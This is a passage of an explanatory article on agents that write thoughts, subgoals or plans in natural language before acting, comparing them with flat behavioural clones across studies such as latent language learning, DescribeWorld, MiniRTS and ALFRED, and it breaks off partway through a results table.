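# Agents that write thoughts, subgoals or plans in natural language before they act

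## What is a language plan, and what is a flat clone?

A language plan is text that an artificial agent writes before it acts and that can then influence its actions. The agent may be a robot arm, a character in a game or a program that operates a computer. The text may be a passing thought ("the ball is in the way"), a subgoal, which is an intermediate step towards completing the task ("open the red door"), or a plan with several steps. Researchers have trained such agents since about 2017. They usually compare them with a flat clone, which learns to copy a demonstrator's actions directly from what the demonstrator saw, with no text in between. Researchers want to know when the agent that writes first does better, and whether the text is the reason.

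### Learning by copying

At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as a camera image and the angles of a robot's joints, and chooses an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy. Most policies give probabilities for actions rather than a single action, so π(a | o, g) stands for the probability of action a given the observation o and the task g. A demonstration is a recording of a person or another program doing the task properly, made up of observations paired with the actions that followed them.

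Behavioural cloning treats learning from these recordings as an ordinary prediction problem. In the simplest version, set out in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026), the trainer splits the recordings into pairs of situation and action, then adjusts the policy to make the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible. Training involves no reward and no trial and error, so it is stable and needs few resources. But it measures the policy only in situations the demonstrator reached, whereas the finished policy has to handle the situations its own actions lead to. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy runs.

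Even a small error rate can make a clone unreliable on long tasks. Suppose a clone picks the wrong action in 1% of steps. It finishes a 100-step task without error with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and a 300-step task with probability about 5%. How much this matters depends on whether the agent can recover. If it can, it makes one bad step per 100 on average, which matters little. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) analyzes the opposite case, where the agent never recovers from its first error. With an error rate of ε, the first error falls on step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and it spoils that step and every later one. At 1% per step, the agent loses about 2 steps on average in a 20-step task and about 7 in a 40-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

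Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that a learner with an error rate of ε on the expert's own situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one mistake may lead to observations that no demonstration covered. Researchers call this compounding error. In the paper's remedy, DAgger, the learner runs, the expert gives the right action for every situation the learner reached, and the learner is trained again with those answers added to the data. This requires an expert on call, which is often too expensive.

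The quadratic figure is a worst case under one way of analysing the problem, and later theory includes both better and worse results. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that cloning with the widely used logarithmic loss can succeed with an amount of data that grows only linearly with task length, provided that the expert is deterministic, the same policy is used at every step, and the learner can represent the expert. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, such as a robot's, errors can grow exponentially with task length even when the physical system is stable.

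Roboticists mostly cope with the problem by predicting several actions at once and executing them as a block, which is called action chunking. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, Lazzati and colleagues measured 89% success with chunks and 69% for a policy that predicts one action at a time. Part of the gain comes from acting on a slightly older observation, which has had less time to drift from what the demonstrator saw. Flat clones therefore differ a good deal in strength, and a language agent that beats a single-step clone may only have beaten a weak baseline.

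### Putting text between seeing and acting

A language plan divides the decision into two parts. A planner reads the observation o and the task g and writes a text m. An executor reads the text along with the observation, and picks the action. In probabilities:

p(a | o, g) = Σₘ p(m | o, g) · p(a | m, o, g)

The sum runs over every text m that the planner might write. Suppose an agent stands before a closed red door, with a key on the floor behind it. The planner writes "open the red door" with probability 0.7 and "lift the key" with probability 0.3. The executor steps forward with probability 0.9 after the first text and 0.2 after the second, so the overall probability of a step forward is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A flat clone fits the left side of the equation directly, so it learns the 0.69 but not the two intentions behind it. The agent with a language plan learns both factors on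 the right. When it runs, it samples one text and acts on that, without computing the sum.

In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) call the two parts the instructor and the executor, and the pair a latent language policy. "Latent" means that nobody supplies the text at test time, so the agent must produce it. A single network can also serve as both parts. The household robot in *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) works this way. Given the task "put away the dishes", its network first writes a subgoal such as "pick up the plate" and then generates the movements.

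In π0.5, the movements depend on the subgoal and the observation but not on the original task, so the executor can learn about the task only through the text. Other designs also show the executor the task. Under the equation, the executor can then ignore m, in which case the right side reduces to the left side and the text doesn't affect the actions.

Language plans also vary in how much they spell out. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) trains robots on commands that range from a whole task ("put the carrot in the pot") through a subgoal ("reach for the carrot") to a bare motion ("move left and close the gripper"). The step between instruction and action doesn't have to be in language. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, lists alternatives that include a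 path drawn on the camera image and a picture of the desired outcome. So if an agent performs better when its decision is split into a plan and an action, that alone doesn't show that putting the plan in words helped.

Training both factors by imitation requires demonstrations with text attached. In *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023), agents imitate a demonstrator's thoughts as well as the actions, and the dataset includes a thought with every observation and action. Because the text is in the data, training no longer requires the sum over texts. Taking the logarithm of the product then separates the two factors, leaving one prediction problem for the text and another for the action.

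Because the two sides of the equation are equal, a flat clone with unlimited demonstrations and a large enough network could learn the same distribution over actions without writing any text. The argument for language plans is therefore that, when data is limited, the two factors are easier to learn than their combination, or carry over better to tasks not in the demonstrations.

### Ninety-six subgoals from fourteen words

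A toy world might have four verbs (find, lift, push, open), six colours and four types of object (ball, key, box, door). These 14 words, plus "the", make 4 × 6 × 4 = 96 subgoals of the form "lift the blue key", though a few, such as "open the red ball", make no sense.

Suppose an executor is trained on 48 of the 96 subgoals, chosen so that each verb and each object type appears in 12 of them and each colour in 8. If "lift the blue key" is not among the 48, the executor has still lifted other things, gone to other blue things and dealt with keys in other ways. Because it has learned the words, it may manage the combination. Another learner might instead receive a separate code for each subgoal, in effect a row of 96 switches with exactly one turned on. The switch for "lift the blue key" was never on during training and shares no part with the switch for "lift the blue ball", so this learner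 can only guess what to do.

The word "may" matters in that argument, because experiments support the argument unevenly. An early test, *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), found that an agent trained on two-word phrases for colour and shape could apply the words in new pairings. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained agents by trial and error in a simulated room to find a whole set of objects but to lift only some of them. The agents lifted the others almost perfectly when told to. They also succeeded more than 90% of the time when told to put objects on a bed or a tray, although they had only ever lifted those objects.

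Agents did badly on other combinations. After practising negated commands such as "find something that is not a box" with only six words, they scored 40% on negated commands with other words. Chance was 50%, so they tended to walk up to the object they should have avoided. Practising with 100 words raised the score to 78%. The camera view also affected results. In a smaller version of the putting task, with ten objects, agents scored 63% in the 3D room and 40% in a grid world seen from above. Centring the grid view on the agent raised the 40% to 60%. To carry out a new combination, agents need to know the words, but they also need enough different words in training and a view in which the same behaviour looks the same from one place to the next.

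Hill and colleagues also tested whether language was responsible, using a collecting task that an agent could learn with or without being told the target. Agents that heard no words still coped with unseen pairings of colour and shape, and with long training the gap between them and the instructed agents became negligible. This counts against the idea that the words were responsible. In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) built an agent whose upper part gives orders to its lower part in sentences. When they replaced the sentences with codes that were derived from them but had no shared parts, the agent struggled to learn its tasks. The two findings are compatible, because what helped in the second experiment was that orders had parts in common, and a code with one slot each for verb, colour and object would have that property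 without being language. Sentences have other advantages, such as being readable by people and resembling the large amount of existing text that agents can learn from.

### Instruction, plan or training target

Language can stand in three places in such an agent, and evidence about one of them does not transfer freely to the rest.

The language can be an instruction supplied from outside. A flat clone may well read such an instruction, since "flat" means only that no text comes between the observation and the action. Hill and colleagues' agents received language this way. Their successes show that a policy can recombine words it is given, but not that an agent could have picked the right words itself. In the toy world, too, something has to decide when "lift the blue key" is the right instruction.

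An agent can also use language as a step between seeing and acting, which is a language plan in the strict sense. Each word takes time to write, so a robot that writes at length before each movement may need several seconds per action.

Finally, an agent can be trained to produce language that it never writes at test time. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained robot policies to produce reasoning text but left the text out of some examples, a technique called reasoning dropout, so that the finished policy could act without writing. The policy kept much of the benefit of training on reasoning. Since the robot wrote no text at test time, the text must have helped during training, by changing what the network learned to pick out in its observations. An agent trained on plans may therefore improve for reasons unrelated to following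 a plan.

Many recent agents start from a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Such models often answer better if they first write out intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought. A vision-language model takes images as well as text, and further training can turn it into a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which outputs a robot's movements. Kadam and Parsa count RT-2 as the first VLA policy. A VLA policy that is trained on demonstrations and writes nothing before it acts is a flat clone that starts from a pretrained model. With embodied chain-of-thought, the policy learns to write about the scene, the plan and the next movement before it acts.

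### What counts as new

Whether an agent copes with novelty depends on what the testers changed. An in-distribution test uses new tasks generated in the same way as the training tasks. Hu and Clune, for instance, test their agents on new mazes from the generator that made the training mazes. A task is out of distribution if the method used to generate the training tasks would rarely or never have produced it. Researchers usually sort test tasks into splits that each differ from training in one stated way, such as longer tasks, new objects or new wording. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues test a real robot separately on familiar tasks, new motions, new spatial relations and unseen objects.

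Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLA policies with near-perfect benchmark results fail after small changes to the scene, so high scores under familiar conditions can mislead. Handling a new combination of familiar words may also require quite different abilities from handling a new word. The executor in the toy world had seen each word in "Lift the blue key" before, but not in that combination. "Lift the blue trumpet" would contain a word it had never seen. From the other 14 words, the executor could work out that it should lift something blue, but not which blue thing is the trumpet.

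## Can a task be learned by searching for the right description?

An executor that understands "lift the blue key" is of little use until something chooses that sentence. One way to choose is to write down many candidate sentences, check how well each accounts for what is known about the task, and keep the best. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) made this a general learning method in *Learning with Latent Language*. In one of their puzzles, "homes" becomes "homq", "inflates" becomes "inflatq" and "clandestine" becomes "clandqtine". A person who notices that "q" replaces each "e" and the letter after it can transform any word, and can state everything they have learned in one sentence.

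In few-shot learning, a learner gets a handful of examples of a new task and must then handle further cases. This is hard for neural networks because they have so many adjustable weights. Countless settings of the weights fit five examples, and most of them fail on a sixth. Andreas and colleagues narrow the choice to behaviours that a sentence can express.

### Sentences in place of weights

The method uses two models, and both learn from tasks that already come with descriptions. The interpreter f(x; w) takes an input x and a description w and makes a prediction. If x is a picture and w is "a red shape is to the right of a circle", the prediction is the probability that the picture fits. Training looks for the weights η with which the supplied descriptions lead to the right answers y:

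η* = argmin over η of Σᵢⱼ L(f(xᵢⱼ; η, wᵢ), yᵢⱼ)

Here i counts tasks, j counts the examples within a task, and the loss L grows as a prediction gets further from the answer.

The proposal model q works in the opposite direction. It reads a task's examples and writes a description. Training adjusts its weights λ to make the supplied description as probable as possible:

λ* = argmax over λ of Σᵢ log q(wᵢ | examples of task i; λ)

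A new task comes with examples but no description, so the text is latent. The learner samples a fixed number of descriptions from q, runs the interpreter on the examples with each of them, and keeps the description with the lowest loss:

w* = argmin over w of Σⱼ L(f(xⱼ; η, w), yⱼ)

It then uses f(x; w*) on new inputs. The weights of both models stay as they were.

Suppose a learner has four pictures of an unknown concept, and the interpreter gives each a probability of 0.9 under one description and 0.5 under another. With the usual logarithmic loss, the first description has a loss of 4 × −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.42 and the second 4 × −ln 0.5 ≈ 2.77, so the learner keeps the first. If all four pictures are positive examples, a description vague enough to fit any picture would also have a low loss. The proposal model is less likely to suggest such a description, because it learned to write from specific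 ones.

### Pictures and strings

The first experiment used ShapeWorld, a generator of simple pictures of coloured shapes. The learner was given four pictures that shared a concept, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and had to decide whether a fifth picture shared it. There were 9,000 training tasks with computer-generated descriptions and 1,000 test tasks, and the learner sampled ten descriptions per task. In the second experiment, the learner was given five words before and after a spelling change and had to apply the same change to a sixth. Crowdworkers had described the rules for 3,000 training tasks. The learner sampled 100 descriptions for each of the 500 test tasks.

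Andreas and colleagues compared the method with two standard kinds of few-shot learner. A multitask learner shares most of its weights across tasks and fits a small set of extra numbers to each new one. A meta-learner is a network that predicts directly from the examples. Neither is a flat clone, meaning an agent that copies actions directly, because the picture and string tasks have no sequence of actions to copy. These tasks test how much a learner can get from a few examples, so the results can't show that an agent with a language plan beats a flat clone.

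| Learner | Pictures, % correct | Strings, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, or leaving the string as it is | 50 | 18 |
| Multitask learner | 59 | 50 |
| Meta-learner | 64 | 62 |
| Meta-learner with descriptions as an extra training target | 64 | 59 |
| Latent language | 70 | 76 |
| Latent language, true description supplied | 78 | – |

The descriptions rarely matched the true ones word for word. Some had the same meaning. For "a white ellipse is to the left of a green cross", the proposal model generated a description that put the cross to the right of the ellipse. Others were partly wrong but still good enough to rule out pictures. On strings, the interpreter could also fail even when the description was correct. Given "change all o to u n", it turned "regulation" into "regulatinun" instead of "regulatiunn".

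The fourth row of the table is a control that tests whether descriptions help when used only as a training target. The control model learned to predict descriptions during training but wrote none afterwards. Compared with the plain meta-learner, it gained nothing on the picture test and lost three points on strings. Andreas and colleagues took this as evidence that language works better as a space to search than as an extra training signal. Their validation results were less clear-cut. On picture concepts absent from training, the control scored 69%, compared with 62% for the plain meta-learner and 72% for latent language.

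Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, found a weakness in the control. It used one network to encode the example pictures and another to encode the picture to be classified. Only the first learned to predict descriptions, so the second overfitted. They built a version that used a single network for both, trained it on the classification loss plus a weighted loss for predicting the description, and discarded the text generator at test time. On a rebuilt ShapeWorld set, this model scored 67.3% and latent language 66.6%, which is too close to separate, while a meta-learner without language scored 60.6%.

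Writing descriptions lowered accuracy when the learner had to sort photographs of birds into five unfamiliar species after seeing one example of each. Latent language scored 54.0%, below the meta-learner's 58.0%, while the model that only trained on descriptions reached 61.2%. With just 20 descriptions per species to learn from, the text generator got basic facts about the birds wrong, and these errors mislead a classifier that relies on the text. For pictures, then, the benefit of language seems to come from training on descriptions.

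The search itself seems to have mattered in the string experiment, which Mu and colleagues did not repeat. On the validation tasks, Andreas and colleagues found that the learner scored 66% with a single sampled description, the same as the meta-learner without language, and 80% when it could choose from 100. The whole advantage therefore came from proposing many rules and testing them against the five examples, which neither meta-learner could do. The selected descriptions also did better than the crowdworkers' own, which gave 75%. Crowdworkers sometimes wrote that they had no idea what the rule was, and for the "homq" puzzle the human description was just the letter "e", while the model wrote out the full rule.

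The string tasks also allowed a direct comparison with a formal language, because the experimenters had generated every rule from a regular expression, a compact code for patterns in text. They trained the same system on these expressions instead of English. It scored 60% with one sample and 76% with 100, the latter four points (20 of the 500 tasks) below English. They suggest that the variety of human wording protected the learner from overfitting. The score rose to 88% when they supplied the correct expression, and the search reached 90% when an exact program for running regular expressions replaced the learned interpreter. English was a slightly better medium for a learned interpreter, but most of the benefit was also available from a code that is built from parts and isn't a natural language. English can also describe tasks for which nobody can write an interpreter by hand, such as recognising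 "a small dog" in a photograph.

### Looking for treasure

In the third experiment, an agent had to walk across a two-dimensional map, avoid water and dig up buried treasure. The treasure was always in the same position relative to some landmark, for instance one square to the right of the triangle, but the landmark moved from map to map. The agent did not know the landmark or the relative position. Digging ended the attempt, whether or not the agent found anything.

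Andreas and colleagues used DAgger to train the interpreter, now a policy that follows a description, on 250 tasks with human descriptions and expert demonstrations. They then tested it on 50 other tasks. The agent has no examples at the start of a new task, so the proposal model generates plausible descriptions without them. The agent sampled 100 descriptions and tried each about ten times, for 1,000 attempts in total. It kept the description that earned the highest reward, then improved the resulting policy by ordinary trial and error.

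Reward was low during the search because most of the descriptions were wrong. Once the agent had settled on one, it immediately did better than a multitask learner with a trainable code for each task, and further practice raised its reward quickly. Exploring with descriptions helps because even a randomly chosen sentence sends the agent to a definite place to dig, while random weights or random moves mostly make it wander aimlessly. But the descriptions also gave the agent information that the multitask learner had to discover, which was that the tasks differed in their landmarks and positions. The experiment had no control that learned to predict the descriptions without searching among them, so it doesn't separate the benefit of that information from the benefit of the search.

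### One demonstration, then a new map

In *One-Shot Learning from a Demonstration with Hierarchical Latent Language*, Weir, Yuan and colleagues (2022) built DescribeWorld, a Minecraft-style grid of eight by eight squares, to test whether an agent can learn a task by watching it done once. The agent watches a scripted expert complete an unfamiliar task, such as building a house on a field, and must then complete the same task on a new map within 300 steps. Copying the expert's moves would fail because everything is in a different place. One of the longer tasks, building a pig barn on dirt and a diamond house on silver flooring, took the expert 24 subgoals and 148 moves.

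Their agent has three parts. A describer turns the demonstration into a description D, such as "build house on field". An instructor reads D, the current map and the inventory and writes the next subgoal m, such as "go to tree and cut wood". An executor turns the subgoal into moves, much as in the two-part agents that Jacob and colleagues study in strategy games. Leaving out the memory of earlier steps:

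D = describer(demonstration)
m = instructor(map, inventory, D)
a = executor(map, inventory, m)

All three learned from text that the experimenters generated from templates. The agent writes one description and acts on it, without comparing candidates as the 2017 learner did.

Weir and colleagues compared this agent with a second one that wrote the description but no subgoals, and with a third that wrote nothing and chose its moves from a numerical summary of the demonstration. The third is close to a flat clone, since it learned by imitation (through DAgger) and no text came between the demonstration and the moves. Besides a random selection of unseen tasks, they prepared four harder splits:

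- *Longer tasks.* The tenth of tasks with the longest expert solutions never appeared in training.
- *Hidden use.* The agent had learned to build a diamond house as a task in itself, but now had to build one on a field.
- *Hidden destination.* Water had appeared in training only as terrain that brought a reward or a penalty, and now the agent had to build on it.
- *Hidden subtask.* The agent had laid wooden flooring and built an iron shrine, and now had to lay iron flooring.

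The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed, as reported by Weir and colleagues. In the last two columns, the full agent received a correct plan from outside, called an oracle plan, instead of using its own.

| Split | No text | Description only | Description and subgoals | Correct description supplied | Correct subgoals supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.2 | 65.1 | 68.4 | 82.1 | 97.2 |
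| Longer tasks | 6.0 | 62.6 | 57.9 | 60.9 | 96.6 |
| Hidden use | 0.3 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 11.8 | 48.6 |
| Hidden destination | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 35.3 |
| Hidden subtask | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 15.6 |

On random unseen tasks, writing a description added 40 points, and writing subgoals as well added three more. But the agent without text never trained on descriptions, so part of the 40 points could come from what the describer learned in training, as happened with pictures. The agent with subgoals also did worse on some tasks. On tasks that involved covering all of one terrain, which means repeating a subgoal as often as the map requires, it completed 38%, while the agent with only a description completed 61%. Where one type of terrain carried a penalty, the agent with subgoals stepped on it 19 times on average, compared with 12 for the agent with only a description and 7 for the expert.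 The executor in the agent with subgoals never sees the description, so it gets information about the penalty only if the instructor includes it in the subgoals.

The language agents did well on longer tasks. The describer identified the goal correctly in 93% of them, and the executor rarely failed when it had correct subgoals, so most of the remaining errors came from the instructor.

Every agent failed on the other three splits. When water was newly used as a building site, the describer never named the right goal. In about half of these failures, it got only the place wrong, for example writing "on field" instead of "on water". Asked to build a diamond house, the instructor gathered the right materials but then wrote "erect diamond shrine" repeatedly until time ran out. In another case it correctly wrote "erect pig shrine", but the executor built an iron shrine. All of these words were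 familiar from training, but putting a sentence between demonstration and action did not ensure that either the component writing it or the component reading it could recombine them.

A search over many descriptions might have saved some of these attempts, since the demonstration would show that a description was wrong. But a search can only find descriptions the proposal model is likely to write, and it doesn't help if the executor can't carry out the right one. Weir and colleagues conclude that latent language alone is no "silver bullet" for compositional generalisation.

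### Rules from good and bad episodes

Both methods so far need a set of described tasks to train on. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava, Colas and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using a pretrained language model, which can already write and interpret descriptions. The agent practises for a while, and then the language model receives the agent's best and worst episodes, labelled as such, and writes a rule that separates them. The agent practises again, guided by the rule, and after more episodes the model writes a new one. The method therefore replaces a poor rule as further experience comes in, instead of ranking a hundred candidates by their loss.

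The rule need not cover everything the agent does. In the simpler tasks, the agent keeps a table of values Q(s, a), its estimate of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. The language model reads the rule and the situation and gives a probability π_L(a | s) to each action. When the agent updates its table, it assumes that its next action will be the one that maximises

Q(s, a) + λ log π_L(a | s)

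where λ sets how much the rule counts. If the rule is "go south on red squares", the second term favours south on red squares and leaves the choice elsewhere to experience.

This happened in a seven-by-seven maze where red marked some squares from which the best move was south, and blue marked some from which it was north and then east. Early rules described a route through one particular maze. By the end, every run had a rule that linked red to south, and 60% had also found the meaning of blue. With the rules, the agent learned its first maze no faster than an ordinary learner with a table of values, but it learned a second maze with the same colour code faster than the alternatives. The comparison with the ordinary learner favours the rules because that learner could not perceive colour. Another learner that could perceive colour also improved quickly at first in the second maze, but took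 longer to reach a good solution. The language model on its own, following the final rules without any learned values, never solved the maze in the time allowed.

The rules also helped people. Srivastava and colleagues asked 50 students to solve a new maze. Those who had read one of the agent's rules needed fewer steps than those who had seen a map of the best moves in an earlier maze with the same colours.

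To test whether the content of the rules mattered, the experimenters also had the language model write rules from episodes with false labels, so bad play could be labelled good. In a signalling game for two agents, the average reward after 1,000 episodes was 0.80 with rules from correctly labelled episodes and 0.45 with rules from mislabelled ones. After 6,000 episodes, the averages were 0.96 and 0.80. Leaving out the bad episodes reduced the final reward less, to 0.91. In a task where one model described photographs of birds so that another could redraw them, rules written from good examples alone tended to include irrelevant habits, such as mentioning what the bird was doing when only its colour mattered.

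False labels are a weak test of whether language itself helps, since a misleading hint in any form would slow an agent down. The experiments don't include an agent that summarizes its experience in another form, such as a learned numerical code. Srivastava and colleagues argue that such a code would need training on many variations of a task before it meant anything, whereas a pretrained language model offers usable abstractions from the first task. If so, the benefit comes from what the model learned from other people's text, and it should be greatest where that text is a good guide to the task.

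The last experiment tested a case where the model's first advice was poor. A robot arm had to lift a heavy paper bag off a shelf, and a vision-language model with no experience of the task recommended grasping the handles, which would tear. After comparing successful and failed grasps, the same model wrote rules for grasping the bag by its middle or bottom. Over 20 runs, the robot that used these rules ended with a higher reward than both a robot that kept to the first advice and one that learned from images and reward alone. It also outperformed them with a different bag in a new place.

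## How do two-part agents pass instructions to themselves?

A learner has time to search for a spelling rule because one rule covers the whole task, but an agent that commands an army or cooks a meal needs a new instruction every few moments, suited to what has just happened. One solution is to train the planner and the executor separately on human examples and connect them only when the agent runs. Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, tried this in a war game.

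### One person gives the orders

MiniRTS is a small real-time strategy game. A player's peasants mine resources and put up buildings, the buildings produce soldiers, and the soldiers attack the enemy base. Most types of soldier are strong against one type and weak against another. For example, spearmen beat cavalry, cavalry beat swordsmen, and swordsmen beat spearmen. The map changes from game to game and hides enemy units that are out of sight, so a player has to scout and then respond to what the enemy is building.

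Hu and colleagues had people play in pairs against scripted opponents. The instructor typed orders but could not move any units. The executor moved the units, and their job was to carry out the orders rather than to win. Both saw the same game. The pairs played 5,392 games, won 58.6% of them and produced 76,045 instructions, 50,669 of them distinct. An average game contained 14 instructions, each leading to about seven actions. The most common instruction was "Attack". Others were more demanding, such as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine" and "If attacked retreat south".

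The recordings show text influencing actions, because one person wrote the orders first and a second person then acted on them. If a single player had added comments afterwards, the text might only have described moves already made.

### Two losses and a decision to speak

The executor network reads the game state and the latest instructions, together written s. It first decides whether all the units should carry on as before. If not, it chooses a type of action for each unit, such as attacking or gathering, and then a target. Training minimises

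L_executor = −log P(c | s) − (1 − c) · Σᵢ log P(aᵢ | s)

where aᵢ is the action that the person gave to unit i, and c is 1 if the person let all the units carry on and 0 otherwise. When c is 1 the second term vanishes, so the network learns about individual actions only from moments when the person changed something.

The planner's loss has the same form:

L_planner = −log P(c | s) − (1 − c) · L_lang

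Here c is 1 if the person gave no new instruction, and L_lang is larger when the planner assigned a lower probability to the instruction the person gave. The first term trains the planner to predict when to give an instruction. If the planner assigns a probability of 0.9 to no new instruction, the loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 when the person gave none, and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 plus L_lang when the person gave one. When the agent plays, a yes-or-no classifier decides at each time step whether the planner should choose a new instruction. The classifier's inputs include the time since the last instruction and a running average of the enemy units that have come into view.

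The planner picks from a list of the 50, 250 or 500 instructions that people used most often. Hu and colleagues also trained a planner that produces instructions word by word, but they tested it on the same lists and left new instructions to future work. The best agent therefore learned when to use sentences that people had already written, rather than composing its own.

During training, the executor received correct instructions written by people in place of the planner's output, a method called teacher forcing. This gives each part clean examples, but neither learns to cope with the other's mistakes. In play, the planner sometimes ordered an attack with units the agent did not have, and the executor then played weakly.

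### From one code per instruction to word order

Every agent played against the flat clone, which copied the human executors' actions without seeing any instructions. The three language agents in the table used the same planner, with a list of 500 instructions, and differed only in how the executor read them.

| Executor | Wins, % | Losses, % | Draws, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat clone (against itself) | 41.2 | 40.7 | 18.1 |
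| One code per instruction | 49.6 | 37.9 | 12.5 |
| Bag of words | 54.2 | 33.9 | 11.9 |
| Words in order | 57.9 | 30.5 | 11.7 |

Because some games ended in draws, 57.9% should be compared with 41.2%, not 50%. Excluding draws, the best agent won about 65% of its games.

The separate codes work like the switches in the toy world, except that all rare instructions share a single code for "unknown". The agent with codes still had a win rate 8.4 points higher than the flat clone's. Its executor could not recombine words, so this part of the gain must come from something else, such as having a plan at all or learning from human plans.

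A bag of words represents an instruction as the sum of one vector per word, so instructions with words in common get similar representations. This added 4.6 points, the experiment's best evidence that shared parts help. However, the codes also wasted data. Each distinct instruction occurred only 1.5 times on average, so in many training examples the executor with codes received only "unknown".

A recurrent network reads words in order, so it can distinguish "attack the dragon with the archer" from "attack the archer with the dragon", which a bag of words cannot. It raised the win rate by another 3.7 points. This gain is the least certain, because the recurrent network predicted human actions hardly better than the bag of words (an average loss of 2.88 against 2.89, with 3.05 for the codes and 3.15 for the flat clone), and the win rates are reported without margins of error.

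Hu and colleagues varied the planner in the same way. The planner that read words in order won 47.8% of games with a list of 50 instructions and 57.9% with 500. The planner with a separate code for each instruction won 44.6% with 50, 49.7% with 250 and 43.1% with 500. A long list seems to help only if the planner can apply what it learned about one instruction to similar ones. Hu and colleagues state that all the language agents beat the flat clone, but a bag-of-words planner with 50 instructions only tied with it, winning 41.3% of games and losing 41.2%.

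The paper attributes the gains to the compositional structure of language, in which sentences are built from reusable parts. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, accepted the paper in 2019, but the published meta-review advised a weaker claim because the experiments did not study compositionality in detail. The meta-reviewer also agreed with a reviewer that human-annotated text is not latent. That objection concerns training, since nobody supplies the instructions when the agent plays.

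### What the flat clone lacked

The flat clone did not use language, and it was also not trained on the 76,045 instructions, which contain a good deal of information about strategy. Training on descriptions can help even when the finished model writes none, as the experiments with bird photographs showed. The study has no clone that learned to predict the instructions but acted without them, so it did not measure that effect.

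The flat clone also had less memory than the language executor. It could see what each unit had been doing but had no record of why. The executor could consult the last five instructions, because a unit may still be following an old order such as "keep scouting". When the executor could see only the current instruction, its win rate fell from 57.9% to 52.9%. The planner also received a running average of enemy units, so its instructions could pass on information to the executor about enemies that had gone out of view.

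An instruction also keeps the agent on one intention until the planner issues another, whereas a flat clone chooses again each time it acts. Learned codes might provide the same memory and commitment without words, but the only codes in this study stood for whole human sentences.

The executor also sometimes acted before it had any instruction. Hu and colleagues had trained both parts purely by imitation, and they thought the executor acted early partly because people had done the same and partly because it had failed to learn how actions depend on instructions. Jacob and colleagues later used the same game to study what happens to the language when both parts are trained together with reward.

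### Subtasks hidden in a silent recording

Collecting data for MiniRTS took two people per game. Most recordings of skilled behaviour contain actions and perhaps a goal, but no commentary. *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language* (Sharma, Torralba and Andreas, 2022) introduces (SL)³, short for semi-supervised skill learning with latent language. The method treats such a recording as a sequence of subtasks with missing descriptions and trains an agent to fill them in.

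Their agent does chores in ALFRED, a simulator of household rooms. It sees through a forward-facing camera and has 12 basic actions for moving and handling objects. The training data contained 2,000 demonstrations annotated with a list of instructions and 19,000 with only a goal, such as "put a clean ladle on the counter". Even the annotated demonstrations did not show which actions belonged to which instruction.

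The planner π_C reads the goal g and the subtasks so far, and writes the next subtask τ. The executor π_E reads the subtask and the camera images and acts until it produces a STOP signal, which returns control to the planner. As in π0.5, the executor learns about the goal only through the text. The planner never sees the room. For a demonstration divided into segments, one per subtask, the probability is proportional to

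Πₛ [ π_C(τₛ | earlier subtasks, g) · Πᵢ π_E(aᵢ | observations, τₛ) · π_E(STOP) ]

where s runs over the segments and i over the actions within a segment. Training looks for the boundaries, the missing descriptions and the network weights that make this product as large as possible. It improves one of them at a time while holding the others fixed.

To find the boundaries, the method asks which division makes the recorded actions most probable under the executor. An average demonstration has 50 actions, and there are about two billion ways to cut 50 actions into ten segments. Nobody has to check them all, because the best division of a long stretch contains the best division of a shorter one. If F(i, j) is the best score for fitting the first i actions to the first j subtasks, then

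F(i, j) = max over k < i of [ F(k, j−1) + log π_E(actions k+1 to i | τⱼ) ]

For 50 actions and ten subtasks, this takes at most about 25,000 comparisons. The executor has not been trained yet in the first round, so a simple statistical model with three hidden states estimates the boundaries from the actions alone. It placed 87.9% of actions correctly.

Next, a third network labels the segments of the 19,000 unannotated demonstrations. It reads the goal, the actions in a segment and those in the following segment, and writes a description. This network resembles the proposal model of Andreas and colleagues, but the method keeps the most probable description without testing alternatives on an interpreter. Finally, all three networks train on the completed data as if the guesses were correct, and the cycle repeats. A wrong label can therefore persist across rounds if the executor learns to fit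 it.

### What a tenth of the annotations bought

Sharma and colleagues compared (SL)³ with two agents of similar design. The flat clone was trained on all 21,000 demonstrations to predict actions from the goal. The unsegmented agent had a planner and an executor, and it was trained with instructions for all 21,000 demonstrations. But it wrote its whole plan first, then turned that plan into one long series of actions. In the main test, the researchers took each agent along the demonstrator's path to the start of a subtask and gave it 20 steps to finish that subtask. The table shows the percentage of subtasks completed.

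| Subtask | Flat clone | Unsegmented, all annotations | (SL)³, 10% of annotations | (SL)³, all annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | 14 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Pick up | 20 | 29 | 50 | 50 |
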